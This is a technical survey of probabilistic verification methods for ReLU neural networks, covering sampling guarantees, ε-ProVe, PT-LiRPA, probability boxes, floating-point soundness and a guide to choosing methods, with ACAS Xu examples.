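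Smooth functions need fewer samples. Lew, Bonalli and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating the Convex Hull of the Image of a Set*, prove that if every boundary input lies within δ of a sample, the hull's error is at most

½(L/r + H)δ²,

where H limits how fast the derivative changes and r is the radius of a ball that can roll along both sides of the input boundary. The error is quadratic in δ because, near an extreme output, a small step along a smooth boundary moves the output mostly sideways.

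ReLU networks generally don't meet these conditions. Their derivative jumps where a unit changes sign, and it can be zero over a whole region, as on the small network's left triangle. An input box also has corners, which a ball rolling inside it can't reach. The error bound is then Lδ, which shrinks more slowly than in the smooth case. With five inputs, halving the bound takes roughly 16 times as many boundary samples, rather than four times as many.

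### Sets that hold most of the probability

A second group of methods gives up on containing every output. Devonport and Arcak fit the smallest norm ball around the samples using scenario optimization. As *DaDRA* (2021), a Python library that includes the method, describes it, the estimate is the set of outputs y with

‖Ay − b‖ ≤ 1,

where A is a symmetric matrix and b is a vector. With the Euclidean norm this set is an ellipsoid. The algorithm minimizes −log det A, which makes the volume as small as possible, while keeping every sampled output inside.

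This is a convex problem, so the scenario formula applies. For n outputs, A has n(n + 1)/2 free entries and b has n. At Δ = β = 0.001, the formula used in SAVER gives 18,838 samples for two outputs and 42,568 for the five outputs of an ACAS Xu network, regardless of the number of inputs. With 99.9% confidence, the ellipsoid then contains at least 99.9% of the output probability.

*GenCtrl* (2026), a toolkit for studying how far users can control generative models, restates a related theorem by Devonport and Arcak. It defines an ε-accurate reachable set as a smallest set with probability 1 − ε. By the theorem, an estimate from enough samples contains such a set with confidence 1 − δ. *GenCtrl* then overstates this result by describing the estimate as containing the true reachable set with probability 1 − δ. In the small network, the range of the samples contains an ε-accurate set with high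 confidence, but it contains the true reachable set, [0, 2], with probability zero.

With a single output, the smallest ball is just the range of the samples, and its ends are known as tolerance limits. Samuel Wilks published the theory in 1942. At least a share R of the probability lies below the largest of n samples with confidence 1 − Rⁿ, which is the rule for zero failures again. The share between the smallest and the largest is at least R with the lower confidence

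1 − nRⁿ⁻¹ + (n − 1)Rⁿ,

because the range can now fall short at both ends.

Conformal prediction gives a weaker guarantee but needs fewer samples. If N sampled outputs and one new output are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, each of the N + 1 values is equally likely to be the largest. The new value therefore exceeds all the others with probability 1/(N + 1), and 999 samples reduce this probability to 0.001. More generally, the new value is at most the k-th smallest sample with probability k/(N + 1).

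This probability is an average over both the sample and the new output, so some samples give a set that holds more than 99.9% of the probability and others give one that holds less. With 999 samples, a set bounded by the largest one holds at least 99.9% only 63% of the time. A guarantee that the set holds 99.9% of the probability with 99.9% confidence is stricter, but the difference shrinks as the sample grows. With 100,000 samples, a conformal set can leave out 99 of them, while a set with the stricter guarantee can leave out about 70.

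When the network has several outputs, the user fits a shape to one sample and uses a second sample to decide how far to enlarge it. A recent variant handles networks too large for exact reachability. The user trains a small ReLU network on the first sample to imitate the large one, then measures the distance between the two networks' outputs on the second sample. If q is a suitable quantile of those distances, the small network's exact reachable set, enlarged by q, contains the large network's next output with the required probability.

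The table applies these methods to the small network, with 0.999 for every probability and confidence level.

| Estimated set | Samples | Guarantee | Can it miss reachable outputs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs up to the largest sample, conformal | 999 | Holds the next output with probability 0.999, averaged over samples | Yes |
| Outputs up to the largest sample, tolerance limit | 6,905 | Holds 99.9% of the probability, with 99.9% confidence | Yes |
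| Smallest to largest sample, tolerance limits | 9,230 | Holds 99.9% of the probability, with 99.9% confidence | Yes |
| Range padded by 0.01, inputs from the edge | 22,850 | Holds every output, with 99.9% confidence | Only if the sample was unlucky |
| Range padded by 0.01, inputs from the whole square | 11.6 million | Holds every output, with 99.9% confidence | Only if the sample was unlucky |

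### ε-ProVe

A verifier can estimate a network's output range from samples instead of computing proven bounds. *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) uses this approach in ε-ProVe, a method that maps the safe part of the input space. ε-ProVe draws 3,500 inputs from a box and runs the network on them. It marks the box safe if every output is acceptable and unsafe if every output is a violation. Otherwise it halves the box and repeats the test on each half, down to a minimum size.

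ε-ProVe guarantees, with 99.9% confidence, that at most 0.5% of the inputs in any box it marks safe violate the target. A box marked safe can therefore still contain rare violations. For the small network and the target y ≤ 1.999, ε-ProVe would mark the whole square safe at the first step in 42% of runs. This would not break the guarantee, because only 0.025% of the square violates the target.

The proof divides the error probability among the boxes in the final map, but it should divide it among all the boxes tested, since any test could accept a bad box. The effect is probably small, because with 3,500 samples per box the stated confidence still holds for up to about 41,000 tests.

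On a network with two inputs, ε-ProVe marked 78.5% of the input space safe in 0.4 seconds. The exact figure, which took almost four hours to compute, was 79.1%. On ACAS Xu network 2-1 and property 2, it returned 2,462 safe boxes covering 97.47% of the input region in 27 seconds. Plain sampling estimated the safe share at 99.25% in under a second, but it does not show where the safe inputs are.

Only 0.75% of inputs to this network are violations, so the guarantee's 0.5% allowance would permit about two thirds of them to lie inside boxes marked safe. On network 3-3, ε-ProVe marked the entire region safe, and the complete verifier VeriNet confirmed that it contains no violation.

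### PT-LiRPA

*Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* presents PT-LiRPA, which runs linear bound propagation with preactivation ranges estimated from samples instead of proven ones.

In the small network, 1,000 samples of each preactivation typically range from about −1.92 to 1.92 instead of −2 to 2. The upper line becomes z/2 + 0.96, and the output bound falls from 3 to 2.92. The new line is slightly too low at z = 2, where it gives 1.96 and the ReLU outputs 2. The output bound still holds because it has slack elsewhere.

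This slack does not always help. Suppose the network also had the unit 10,000 × ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1.999), which is active only in a tiny corner of the square but raises the output there to as much as 12. A random sample of 350,000 inputs would miss that corner about 96% of the time. The unit would then appear always inactive in the sampled range, and the verifier would report a bound of about 3.

The paper proves two guarantees. The first uses tolerance limits to show, with a chosen confidence, that the final bound holds for at least a share R of the inputs. It does not rule out counterexamples in the remaining share, which can be large because the proof divides it among all the units. Even if each unit gets its own 350,000 samples, the formula at 99% confidence gives R of about 93% for two layers of 1,024 units and 60% for five layers of 2,048. The proof also applies a one-sided formula to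 a range with both a lower and an upper limit. For R = 0.999 and 6,905 samples, the confidence for one unit is therefore 99.2%, not the 99.9% that formula gives.

The second guarantee covers every input. PT-LiRPA extends each end of a sampled range by

(gap between the two most extreme samples)/((1 − p)^(−a) − 1),

where p is the error probability allowed for that end. The exponent a describes the tail: the probability of landing within t of the true extreme is proportional to tᵃ for small t. In the example with the rarely active unit, where a is 2, this correction would usually extend the range far enough to show that the unit can become active.

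The formula's exponent appears to be wrong. If the two most extreme samples lie at distances d₁ < d₂ from the true extreme, then (d₁/d₂)ᵃ is uniform between 0 and 1 in the limit of many samples, so the exponent should be −1/a, not −a. With the printed exponent, the confidence for one end is (1 − p)^(a²) rather than 1 − p. For the sum of five uniform inputs, where a = 5, setting p = 0.01 gives 78% confidence instead of 99%.

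Even with the right exponent, the result is valid only in the limit of many samples, and image classifiers are far from that limit. For example, a first-layer unit that adds 784 pixel changes, each uniform between −0.01 and 0.01, has a true maximum of 7.84, but the largest of 350,000 samples is typically about 0.75. Samples so far from the maximum contain almost no information about the tail near it.

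The joint confidence for m units is 1 − 2mp, so reaching 99% for 2,048 units requires a p of about 0.0000024. The corrections reported for ReLU networks, which average 7% to 13% of the most extreme sampled value, use p = 0.01. At the smaller p they would be about 4,000 times as large, which would probably make the ranges wider than the proven ones. This is hard to reconcile with the tight bounds in later experiments, which are reported with a joint confidence of at least 99%. Branch and bound adds to the problem because it draws new ranges for every sub-problem, while the stated confidence covers only one set.

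In the paper's example, a network with two inputs and two hidden layers, the corrected range for the output ends at 18.83, just below the true maximum of 18.89. The final linear bound, 24.3, is valid. On one digit classifier, the final bounds for all ten outputs also contained the exact ranges.

The main experiment measures the certified radius, which is how much every pixel can change before the method fails to certify the classification, averaged over ten images per network. PT-LiRPA improved most over PROVEN on a classifier of small colour images, where it raised the radius from 0.00264 to 0.00874, a factor of 3.31. Plain CROWN, whose bounds are proven, certified a radius of 0.00241. On the smallest ReLU digit classifier, PT-LiRPA and PROVEN were almost equal, at 0.0558 and 0.0556. The PROVEN figures come from its original paper, so the images may differ.

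Adding PT-LiRPA to α,β-CROWN also produced answers to some 2022 competition problems on which α,β-CROWN alone had timed out. On 72 problems with colour images, undecided cases fell from two to zero and total time fell from 1,554 to 409 seconds. On 24 TinyImageNet problems, undecided cases fell from six to zero. The answer was "robust" in all eight cases, but the experiment cannot show whether this is correct, because α,β-CROWN had neither proved the properties nor found a counterexample.

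## What the guarantees assume about inputs and arithmetic

A guarantee on the satisfaction probability applies to a real system only if the system's inputs follow the assumed distribution and its computer's arithmetic is close enough to exact arithmetic. Some verifiers also truncate the input distribution or estimate probabilities by sampling, which can make a bound less certain than it looks.

### How much a wrong distribution matters

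Suppose the small network's two inputs are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The two preactivations are then independent as well, and the probability that y ≤ 1.5 is

Φ(√2·a) − Φ(a)(1 − Φ(a)), with a = 0.75/σ.

For σ = 0.25 this gives 0.9986, so the network meets a requirement of 0.995. If the true standard deviation is 0.3, the probability is 0.9936 and the network does not meet the requirement. Violations are then 4.7 times as likely as the engineer believes.

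The probabilities of rarer failures are more sensitive to errors in the assumed input distribution. Suppose a failure occurs when a Gaussian input is more than five assumed standard deviations above its mean. If the true standard deviation is 10% larger than assumed, the failure is almost ten times as likely as calculated.

Ignoring correlation between inputs hardly affects the result for the small network. With σ = 0.5, the satisfaction probability is 0.921 if the inputs are independent and 0.933 if x₂ always equals x₁. The effect can be much larger with many inputs. For example, the sum of 784 independent pixel noises, each with standard deviation σ, stays below 100σ with probability 0.9998. If 1% of each pixel's variance instead comes from a shared fluctuation, such as a change in overall brightness, the standard deviation of the sum rises from 28σ to 83σ, and the probability falls to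 0.885.

An engineer can easily account for a known correlation between Gaussian inputs by adding a linear layer to the network. If the distribution is unknown, the engineer can test the network on recorded inputs instead of simulated ones. This can take thousands of independent recordings, and the guarantee assumes that future inputs will follow the same distribution as the recorded ones.

### Probability boxes

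A probability box, or p-box, describes an input whose distribution is only partly known. It consists of two cumulative distribution functions, F₁ and F₂, and represents every distribution with

F₁(t) ≤ P(X ≤ t) ≤ F₂(t) for all t.

If the distribution is fully known, F₁ and F₂ are equal. If only the range is known, F₂ jumps from 0 to 1 at the left end of the range and F₁ jumps at the right end. Measurements can also provide the two functions. By the DKW inequality, 1,000 independent measurements determine the distribution function to within 0.062 everywhere, with 99.9% confidence.

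For example, suppose a sensor adds an unknown constant error between −0.2 and 0.2 to x₁ in the small network. Then x₁ is uniform on an interval of length 2 whose centre lies between −0.2 and 0.2, while x₂ is still uniform between −1 and 1 and independent of x₁. The distribution functions for errors of −0.2 and 0.2 bound the p-box for x₁. Larger values of x₁ make a violation more likely, so the satisfaction probability falls from 0.959 at an error of −0.2 to 0.759 at an error of 0.2. No verifier can narrow this range without more information about the sensor.

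Goubault and Putot (2024), in *A Zonotopic Dempster-Shafer Approach to the Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks*, compute such ranges for ReLU networks. A Dempster-Shafer structure is a list of sets with a probability attached to each. It specifies how much probability belongs to each set but not where in the set it lies. Their method has four steps:

1. Divide each input's p-box into n intervals of probability 1/n. The i-th interval runs from the point where F₂ reaches (i − 1)/n to the point where F₁ reaches i/n.
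2. Combine the intervals into boxes. The method assumes independent inputs, so a box's probability is the product of its intervals' probabilities.
3. Pass each box through the network as a zonotope, over-approximating every ReLU whose sign is undecided.
4. Add the probabilities of the boxes whose final zonotope lies entirely inside the target set. This is the lower bound. For the upper bound, add the probabilities of all boxes whose zonotope touches the target set.

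In the sensor example, dividing the p-box for x₁ into four gives the intervals [−1.2, −0.3], [−0.7, 0.2], [−0.2, 0.7] and [0.3, 1.2]. They overlap because the sensor error could shift the probability in either direction. If x₂ is also divided into four, the 16 boxes bound the satisfaction probability between 0.5 and 1. More intervals bring these bounds close to 0.759 and 0.959. With no sensor error, 16 boxes give bounds of 0.75 and 1.

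Zonotopes matter because they record how the hidden units depend on each other. Goubault and Putot's test network has the same hidden layer as the small network, and its second output is the small network's y. The inputs are uniform, with x₁ between −2 and 2 and x₂ between −1 and 1, so the exact probability that y ≥ 2 is 0.25. The table compares their method with a simpler version that stores a separate list of intervals for each unit.

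| Intervals per input | Separate intervals for each unit | Zonotopes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.5 |
| 10 | 0 to 0.7 | 0.2 to 0.3 |
| 100 | 0.05 to 0.52 | 0.25 to 0.26 |
| 1,000 | 0.062 to 0.502 | 0.25 to 0.251 |

The simpler version has to allow for every possible dependence between the two hidden units when it adds them, so adding more intervals hardly helps beyond a certain point.

### Results on ACAS Xu

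Goubault and Putot also compared their method with ProbStars on nine ACAS Xu networks, using Gaussian inputs restricted to the region of property 2. They divided the five inputs into 5, 80, 50, 6 and 5 intervals, giving 600,000 boxes. The table shows bounds on the violation probability. The ProbStar figures come from its developers and are listed first with stars of probability below 10⁻⁵ dropped, then with every star kept.

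| Network | Zonotopes | Time | ProbStar, small stars dropped | Time | ProbStar, all stars | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-6 | 0% to 2.0% | 46 s | 0.0% to 5.3% | 207 s | 0.002% | 1,424 s |
| 2-2 | 0.4% to 8.1% | 48 s | 2.0% to 9.4% | 299 s | 3.54% | 2,103 s |
| 2-9 | 0% to 7.7% | 51 s | 0.0% to 10.7% | 505 s | 0.10% | 4,561 s |
| 3-1 | 1.7% to 8.8% | 44 s | 3.1% to 7.3% | 203 s | 4.45% | 1,086 s |
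| 3-6 | 1.7% to 11.1% | 52 s | 2.1% to 10.7% | 452 s | 3.36% | 5,224 s |
| 3-7 | 0.0% to 13.6% | 44 s | 0.2% to 7.5% | 331 s | 0.40% | 2,598 s |
| 4-1 | 0.0% to 5.4% | 41 s | 0.1% to 7.2% | 305 s | 0.23% | 1,871 s |
| 4-7 | 1.3% to 10.6% | 44 s | 2.1% to 10.8% | 419 s | 4.10% | 3,408 s |
| 5-3 | 0% to 3.9% | 40 s | 0.0% to 3.3% | 140 s | below 0.001% | 419 s |

The zonotope method was the fastest on every network, but its interval was narrower than ProbStar's on only three of the nine. Goubault and Putot chose the numbers of intervals by hand. When an automatic rule chose them for network 1-6, the method took 112 seconds and gave an upper bound of 2.8%. On a rocket landing controller with nine inputs, the zonotope method gave narrower intervals than ProbStar on all four problems and took 69 to 84 seconds, compared with ProbStar's 449 to 2,216.

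These tests used a single known Gaussian input distribution, so the width of the bounds comes from the method, not from uncertainty about the distribution. On network 3-7, the upper bound is 34 times the value ProbStar computed with all stars.

With a real p-box, it is harder to tell how much of the bounds' width comes from the method, because the true range is usually unknown. In *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks with Sampling-Based Probability Box Propagation*, Chwiałkowski, Goubault and Putot (2026) address this by covering the input p-box with samples and running them through the network. They prove that a dense enough covering represents the output's uncertainty accurately, and they bound the error. On ACAS Xu, they use the method as a verifier and as a partial check on how loose the zonotope bounds are.

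In the sensor example, such a check would sample the network with sensor errors of −0.2 and 0.2, giving satisfaction probabilities of about 0.959 and 0.759. The 16-box lower bound of 0.5 is about 0.26 below the smaller of these, so that gap comes from the method rather than from the unknown sensor error. In a larger problem, a gap could also mean that the samples missed the worst distribution in the p-box. A denser covering makes this less likely but takes more runs of the network.

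### Inputs with unknown dependence

Goubault and Putot's zonotope method assumes independent inputs. If the user knows each input's distribution but not how the inputs depend on each other, the range of possible satisfaction probabilities can be wide. In the small network with uniform inputs between −1 and 1, every input with x₁ > 0.75 violates y ≤ 1.5, and none with x₁ ≤ 0.5 does. Between these values, whether the input violates the bound depends on x₂. The satisfaction probability can therefore be anywhere from 0.75 to 0.875, depending on which values of x₁ and x₂ occur together.

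The version with separate intervals can handle unknown dependence, but its bounds are then looser. On Goubault and Putot's test network with Gaussian inputs, dropping the independence assumption widened the interval for P(y ≥ 2) from [0, 0.2] to [0, 0.59].

Pifarre-Esquerda and colleagues propose a method for dependence that is partly known. It uses copulas, which describe dependence separately from the individual distributions. For two inputs, the copula C(u, v) is the probability that the first input is in the lowest share u of its distribution and the second is in the lowest share v of its own. The probability that both are in their top quarter is then

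1 − 0.75 − 0.75 + C(0.75, 0.75).

Under independence, C(0.75, 0.75) = 0.5625, so the result is 0.0625. If the dependence is unknown, C(0.75, 0.75) can be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.75, and the result anywhere from 0 to 0.25. Pifarre-Esquerda and colleagues use lower and upper bounds on the copula to find the lowest and highest possible probability of each box. They update the boxes and the copula bounds after every layer, so the method also tracks the dependence that the network creates.

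Computation grows exponentially with the number of units per layer. With just two intervals per unit, a layer of 50 units has about 10¹⁵ combinations. Pifarre-Esquerda and colleagues have not yet implemented the method and expect to need ways of merging intervals to keep it practical.

### Cutting off the tails

Methods that cut off the tails of a Gaussian have to count the lost probability as undecided.

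ProbStar leaves out the tails of the input distribution, which affects its result for ACAS Xu property 4 on network 1-9, where four of the five inputs vary. Goubault and Putot proved that the violation probability is 1 for inputs restricted to the region. With every star kept, ProbStar gives 0.989244, which is 0.9973⁴, the probability that four independent Gaussian inputs all fall within three standard deviations of their means. The missing 1.1% is the probability that at least one input falls outside that range.

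The same omission could hide violations. For property 2, all five inputs vary, and the tails contain 1.3% of the probability. If the inputs were unbounded Gaussians, the violation probability on network 2-9 could be from 0.10% to 1.44%.

The simplest remedy is to use a larger region. To hold 99.9% of the probability, a box must extend about 3.7 standard deviations on either side of the mean for five inputs and 4.8 for 784. But wider input ranges loosen the linear bounds, which can leave more of the region undecided.

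The shape of the region also matters. In *BaB-prob*, the bounded region is a ball or ellipsoid that holds 99.7% of the probability. With 784 inputs of standard deviation σ, the ball's radius is about 30σ, while a box with the same probability extends 4.6σ each way. The ball allows a single pixel to change far more than the box does, but limits the sum of all pixel changes to about 840σ, compared with 3,600σ for the box.

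The test of *BaB-prob* on toy networks restricts the Gaussian to this ball. A proof that the restricted input satisfies the property with probability 0.95 guarantees only 0.95 × 0.997 ≈ 0.947 for the original Gaussian. Proving 0.953 for the restricted input would be enough to guarantee 0.95 for the original.

PV avoids a fixed cut-off by splitting unbounded ranges, which requires some extra boxes. The sampling toolbox of Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues also needs no cut-off.

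### Sampling inside an analytic verifier

The proofs in *BaB-prob* assume exact branch probabilities, but the implementation estimates each one from N = 100,000 samples, because computing them exactly takes too long with many inputs. If P̂ is the estimated lower bound and η is the required probability, the paper calculates the confidence as

1 − exp(−Nε²/(2V + 2ε/3)), with ε = P̂ − η.

V is the sum of p(1 − p) over all branches, where p is a branch's estimated probability.

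With a single branch and η = 0.95, an estimate of 0.953 gives a confidence of 99.995%, while 0.952 gives only 98.7%. Many branches require a larger margin because each has its own sampling error. If the probability is spread over thousands of small branches, the estimate must be about 0.963 to reach a confidence of 99.99%.

In more than 99.5% of the verified problems, the calculated confidence was above 99.99%. The paper counts the rest as successes too. The calculated confidence is somewhat too high because the formula uses estimated variances in place of the true ones. It also treats the branches and the margin as fixed in advance, although the algorithm checks repeatedly and stops when the confidence is high enough.

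A simple remedy is to fix the branches when the algorithm stops, draw one new sample, and count how many of its inputs fall in the parts proved acceptable. Because these parts don't overlap, the count follows a binomial distribution, and the rules for plain sampling apply.

But if a guarantee with some chance of error is good enough, it is simpler to run the network on the samples directly. By the same formula, if 96% of the outputs are acceptable, about 7,700 runs are enough to show with 99.99% confidence that the satisfaction probability is at least 0.95. *BaB-prob* uses 100,000 samples for each probability it estimates. Its linear bounds would offer an advantage if a program also computed the branch probabilities with guaranteed error limits, but that step takes a lot of computation and the implementation avoids it.

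ProbStars also rely on numerical estimates of each star's probability. On property 4 and network 1-9, dropping small stars gave the interval [0.9796, 0.98], which does not contain the 0.989244 computed with all stars. Dropping stars should widen the bounds but keep the true value inside them. If both runs used the same settings, the most likely cause is error in the estimated probabilities.

### Rounding in the verifier

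Boetius and colleagues note that an implementation of PV has to account for floating-point errors when it computes probabilities. Theirs does not, but they say the method could be extended to do so.

Rounding errors can add up when a program sums many small probabilities. Suppose a verifier using 32-bit numbers has a lower bound of 0.9 and then proves a million more boxes acceptable, each with probability 4 × 10⁻⁸. The true total is 0.94. But near 0.9, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart, so each addition rounds up to the next one. The program reports about 0.96 and wrongly certifies that the network meets a requirement of 0.95.

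With 64-bit numbers, the error in this sum would be at most about one in ten billion. The program can remove the remaining risk by rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up at every step, including when it bounds the network's output. This makes the bounds slightly wider and the computation slower.

### Rounding in the deployed network

The network itself also runs in floating-point arithmetic, a problem that careful rounding in the verifier does not solve. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) distinguishes theoretical soundness, which concerns the network computed with exact real numbers, from practical soundness, which concerns the network as it actually runs.

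The two can differ because the result of a floating-point sum depends on the order of its terms. Working from left to right in 64-bit arithmetic, a computer can get 0 for 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ but gets 1 for 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1. The order in a real system can depend on its processor, its software library and how many inputs it processes together.

For most networks, rounding has little effect on the satisfaction probability. If it changes the small network's output by at most one millionth, the probability that y ≤ 1.5 changes by about 3 × 10⁻⁷. The effect is larger if the output is constant over a region and lies exactly on the edge of the target set. Suppose the small network's last layer also added the constants 0.1 and 0.2, and the target were y ≤ 0.3. In exact arithmetic, every input in the left triangle would give 0.3, so the satisfaction probability would be 0.25. In 64-bit arithmetic, 0.1 + 0.2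 is slightly more than 0.3, so the probability would be 0. Shrinking the target set by a proven limit on the rounding error prevents proofs that hold only in exact arithmetic, but rejects some networks that meet the requirement.

Someone who deliberately alters a network can make the difference much larger. Szász and colleagues modified a handwritten-digit classifier so that its behaviour depended on the computing environment. One version was 98.11% accurate in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% accurate in 32-bit arithmetic. Another version's accuracy on a graphics processor depended on whether the program processed images one at a time or in groups of ten.

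They tested eight verifiers on these networks, including β-CROWN, which is now part of α,β-CROWN. All eight failed to detect the change in behaviour in at least two of the altered networks. Some of the verifiers round their own calculations carefully, but this only protects their conclusions about the network in exact arithmetic.

An earlier paper, *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020), presents an efficient way to find inputs that show that two verifiers are unsound. According to Szász and colleagues, that attack works only if the verifier and the deployed network use different precision. They also describe a 2021 attack by Zombori and colleagues that exploits numerical errors in the optimization software some verifiers use.

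These results all concern deterministic verifiers, but the same problem affects probabilistic methods such as PV and *BaB-prob*, which use the same linear bounds. A proof that a network satisfies its specification with probability at least 0.999 applies to the network in exact arithmetic, and an altered network could behave differently on almost every input once deployed.

Szász and colleagues say that bound propagation would be practically sound if it followed the deployed network's exact order of operations, precision and rounding. The proof would then apply to only one computing environment, which would have to perform operations in the same order every time. *TAO* (2025) notes that software libraries can enforce a fixed order but take significant engineering effort and slow the network down. Fixed-point arithmetic is another option because its rounding errors have a known limit, but it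 requires converting the network to numbers with a fixed number of digits.

Sampling can avoid the difference between the two networks by running the actual software on the actual hardware. The result then includes rounding effects, and the usual confidence formula applies. But the samples must come from the conditions in which the system will operate. A million successful runs on a test computer would not reveal that a network had been altered to fail only on the aircraft's processor.

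## Which method suits which problem

Published comparisons rarely cover more than two or three kinds of method. Tran and colleagues made the widest one on a single network, running deterministic verifiers, exact probability computation and plain sampling on property 2 of ACAS Xu network 1-6.

### Six runs on one network

| Method | What it looks for | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| nnenum | One counterexample | Found | 1.6 s |
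| Marabou | One counterexample | Found | 167 s |
| NNV | All counterexamples | Found | 13,740 s |
| ProbStar, every star kept | Violation probability | 9.07 × 10⁻⁶ | 1,287 s |
| ProbStar, stars below 10⁻⁵ dropped | Bounds on the violation probability | 3.88 × 10⁻⁶ to 0.054 | 228 s |
| 10 million random samples | Estimate of the violation probability | 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 223 s |

A tool like nnenum suits someone who only needs to know whether a violation exists. Random sampling found one violation for every 56 seconds of running time, so even stopping at the first one would usually have taken much longer than nnenum's 1.6 seconds.

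NNV and ProbStar both follow every linear piece, and ProbStar counted 376,352 of them. ProbStar took a tenth of NNV's time even though it also computed probabilities. But NNV was faster on two easier problems, property 3 on network 1-7 and property 4 on network 1-9, where it took about 1 second and ProbStar took about 7.

In those two problems, every input in the region violates the property, and the region covers only about 500 pieces. Exact computation was therefore much faster than running 10 million samples, which took more than 200 seconds. But far fewer samples would have been enough to see that every output fails. The sampling was also slow for such a small network, at about 45,000 runs per second. Webb and colleagues ran 10 billion samples in about three minutes on another small collision-detection network.

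Dropping the low-probability stars made ProbStar almost six times faster, but it raised the upper bound to about 6,000 times the value computed with every star. In the same 228 seconds, sampling can give a much narrower range, though that range holds only at some confidence level.

All the ProbStar figures in the table leave out the 1.34% of the Gaussian distribution that lies outside the input region. Counting that part as unknown raises the upper bound from 9.07 × 10⁻⁶ to 0.0134, or to 0.067 if the small stars are dropped too. That part is irrelevant to Property 2 as written, which applies only to inputs inside its region, but it matters if the requirement covers every noisy measurement the aircraft might receive.

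### Why the exact and sampled figures disagree

With a violation probability of 9.07 × 10⁻⁶, we would expect about 91 violations in 10 million samples, but the sampling run found 4. If that probability were correct, the chance of finding so few would be about 1 in 10³³. Tran and colleagues don't explain the difference.

Scaling explains very little of the discrepancy. In the two easier problems, sampling gives a violation probability of 1 while ProbStar gives 0.987 and 0.989, so the samples evidently all came from inside the region. Adjusting for this changes the prediction for network 1-6 by only 1.4%.

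Numerical error in ProbStar is one possible cause. The 80,621 violating output sets have an average probability of about 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, and ProbStar has to estimate each probability numerically. Overestimating each one by about 10⁻¹⁰ would account for the whole gap. The figure may also be unstable, since ProbStar's developers had previously reported 0.002% for the same network and property, about twice the value in the table. But the error may instead be in the sampling code, for example if it used a different input distribution.

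A billion samples from independently written code should show whether ProbStar or the sampling run is right. They would contain about 9,000 violations if ProbStar is right and about 400 if the sampling run is. Until someone does this, ProbStar can be called "exact" only in how it divides the input region, because the probability it reports could be off by a factor of 20 or more.

Both figures put violations well below 0.01%, but when Li and colleagues reran ProbStar on this network, they reported a satisfaction probability of at most 0.9972, which would mean at least 28,000 violations in 10 million samples. Their upper bounds on the other eight networks match those ProbStar's developers had published, so 0.9972 is probably an error. Combining it with the regression-tree interval therefore does not justify concluding that the satisfaction probability lies between 0.985 and 0.997.

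### What decides the choice

The limits in the next table are rough and come from published tests rather than theory. "Certain" means that the guarantee has no confidence level, although rounding and programming errors can still invalidate it.

| Method | Needs weights | Size of problem | Input distribution | Violation probability | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic verifier | Yes | Thousands of inputs if each varies little | Any, if a bounded region holds most of it | Zero on that region | Certain |
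| Plain sampling | No | Any | Any the user can sample | Above about 10⁻⁶ | Chosen confidence |
| Multilevel splitting | No | Any | One the user can sample in small steps | 10⁻⁹ or lower | Estimate only |
| Importance sampling after a complete search | Yes | Small networks | Gaussian | Very small | Chosen confidence |
| Exact enumeration (ProbStar) | Yes | About 5 inputs and 300 ReLUs | Truncated Gaussian | Any | Certain, apart from numerical integration |
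| Input splitting (PV, regression trees) | Yes | Up to about 7 inputs | One with a formula for the probability of a box | Above about 0.1% | Certain |
| ReLU splitting (BaB-prob) | Yes | Tens to thousands of inputs | Mainly Gaussian | A few percent | Confidence, because it samples |
| Zonotopes with probability boxes | Yes | 5 to 9 inputs | Only partly known | A few percent | Certain |

The number of inputs is usually the first thing to check, but a problem with many inputs can still be easy. One benchmark in the *BaB-prob* tests has 400 to 800 inputs, yet PV decided 94% of its problems. PROVEN, which never splits, decided 92%, so a single pass of linear bounds was enough for most of them. That pass takes a few hundredths of a second, so it is worth trying before slower methods.

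Discrete inputs can make the problem even simpler, because one can run the network on every possible combination of values. On the census benchmark of Boetius and colleagues, this was faster than PV for up to three variables. Four variables give 38,000 combinations, and PV becomes faster as the number of combinations grows.

The allowed inputs may form a polytope instead of a box. PV can handle this by bounding the probability that an input lands in the polytope and the probability that it lands there and has an acceptable output. Dividing the second by the first gives the satisfaction probability for inputs in the polytope. This works only if the polytope has positive probability, and the division can widen the bounds considerably if that probability is small.

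A proof can take less time than a statistical guarantee. On ACAS Xu network 4-3, PV proved in 10 seconds that at most 2.92% of inputs violate property 2, while ε-ProVe took 65 seconds to reach an upper bound of 3.61% with 99.9% confidence. On network 4-9, ε-ProVe reached a tighter bound in less time, with 0.73% in 20 seconds compared with PV's 1.55% after a minute. PV gave a tighter bound in less time in 13 of 36 cases. Plain sampling would be better than either method if the user only wants an estimate of the probability.

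The method of Li and colleagues can't be used without access to the network's weights. They describe the network as a black box, but their method uses CROWN, which needs every weight to bound the output on each input box. The activation function also matters, since ProbStar handles only piecewise linear functions such as ReLU, while CROWN also handles tanh.

### A controller with five inputs

Suppose an engineer has to prove that a controller with Gaussian noise on its five inputs, such as ACAS Xu network 1-6, has a violation probability of at most 2%.

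The engineer should start with a deterministic verifier, since a proof that no violation exists would make a probability estimate unnecessary. The faster deterministic analysis is worth trying first. *NNV* (2020), which introduced the tool of that name, reports results for property 3 on all 45 ACAS Xu networks. Star sets without splitting took 52 seconds and proved the property for 29 networks. Exact star sets took 1,371 seconds and settled all 45, with 42 proofs and 3 counterexamples. For network 1-6 and property 2, nnenum finds a counterexample in 1.6 seconds, so the engineer needs the probability of a violation.

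The next step is to run the network on a quick sample of random inputs. If 5% of the outputs fail, the network almost certainly misses the 2% limit, and trying to prove that it meets the limit is pointless. Here, 6,905 samples would probably contain no violations. That result would certify with 99.9% confidence that the violation probability is at most 0.1%, and many projects could stop at this point.

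If a proof is needed, the regression trees of Li and colleagues take 47 seconds to give an upper bound of 1.53%, which meets the requirement. PV is a good alternative, particularly if the inputs are not Gaussian.

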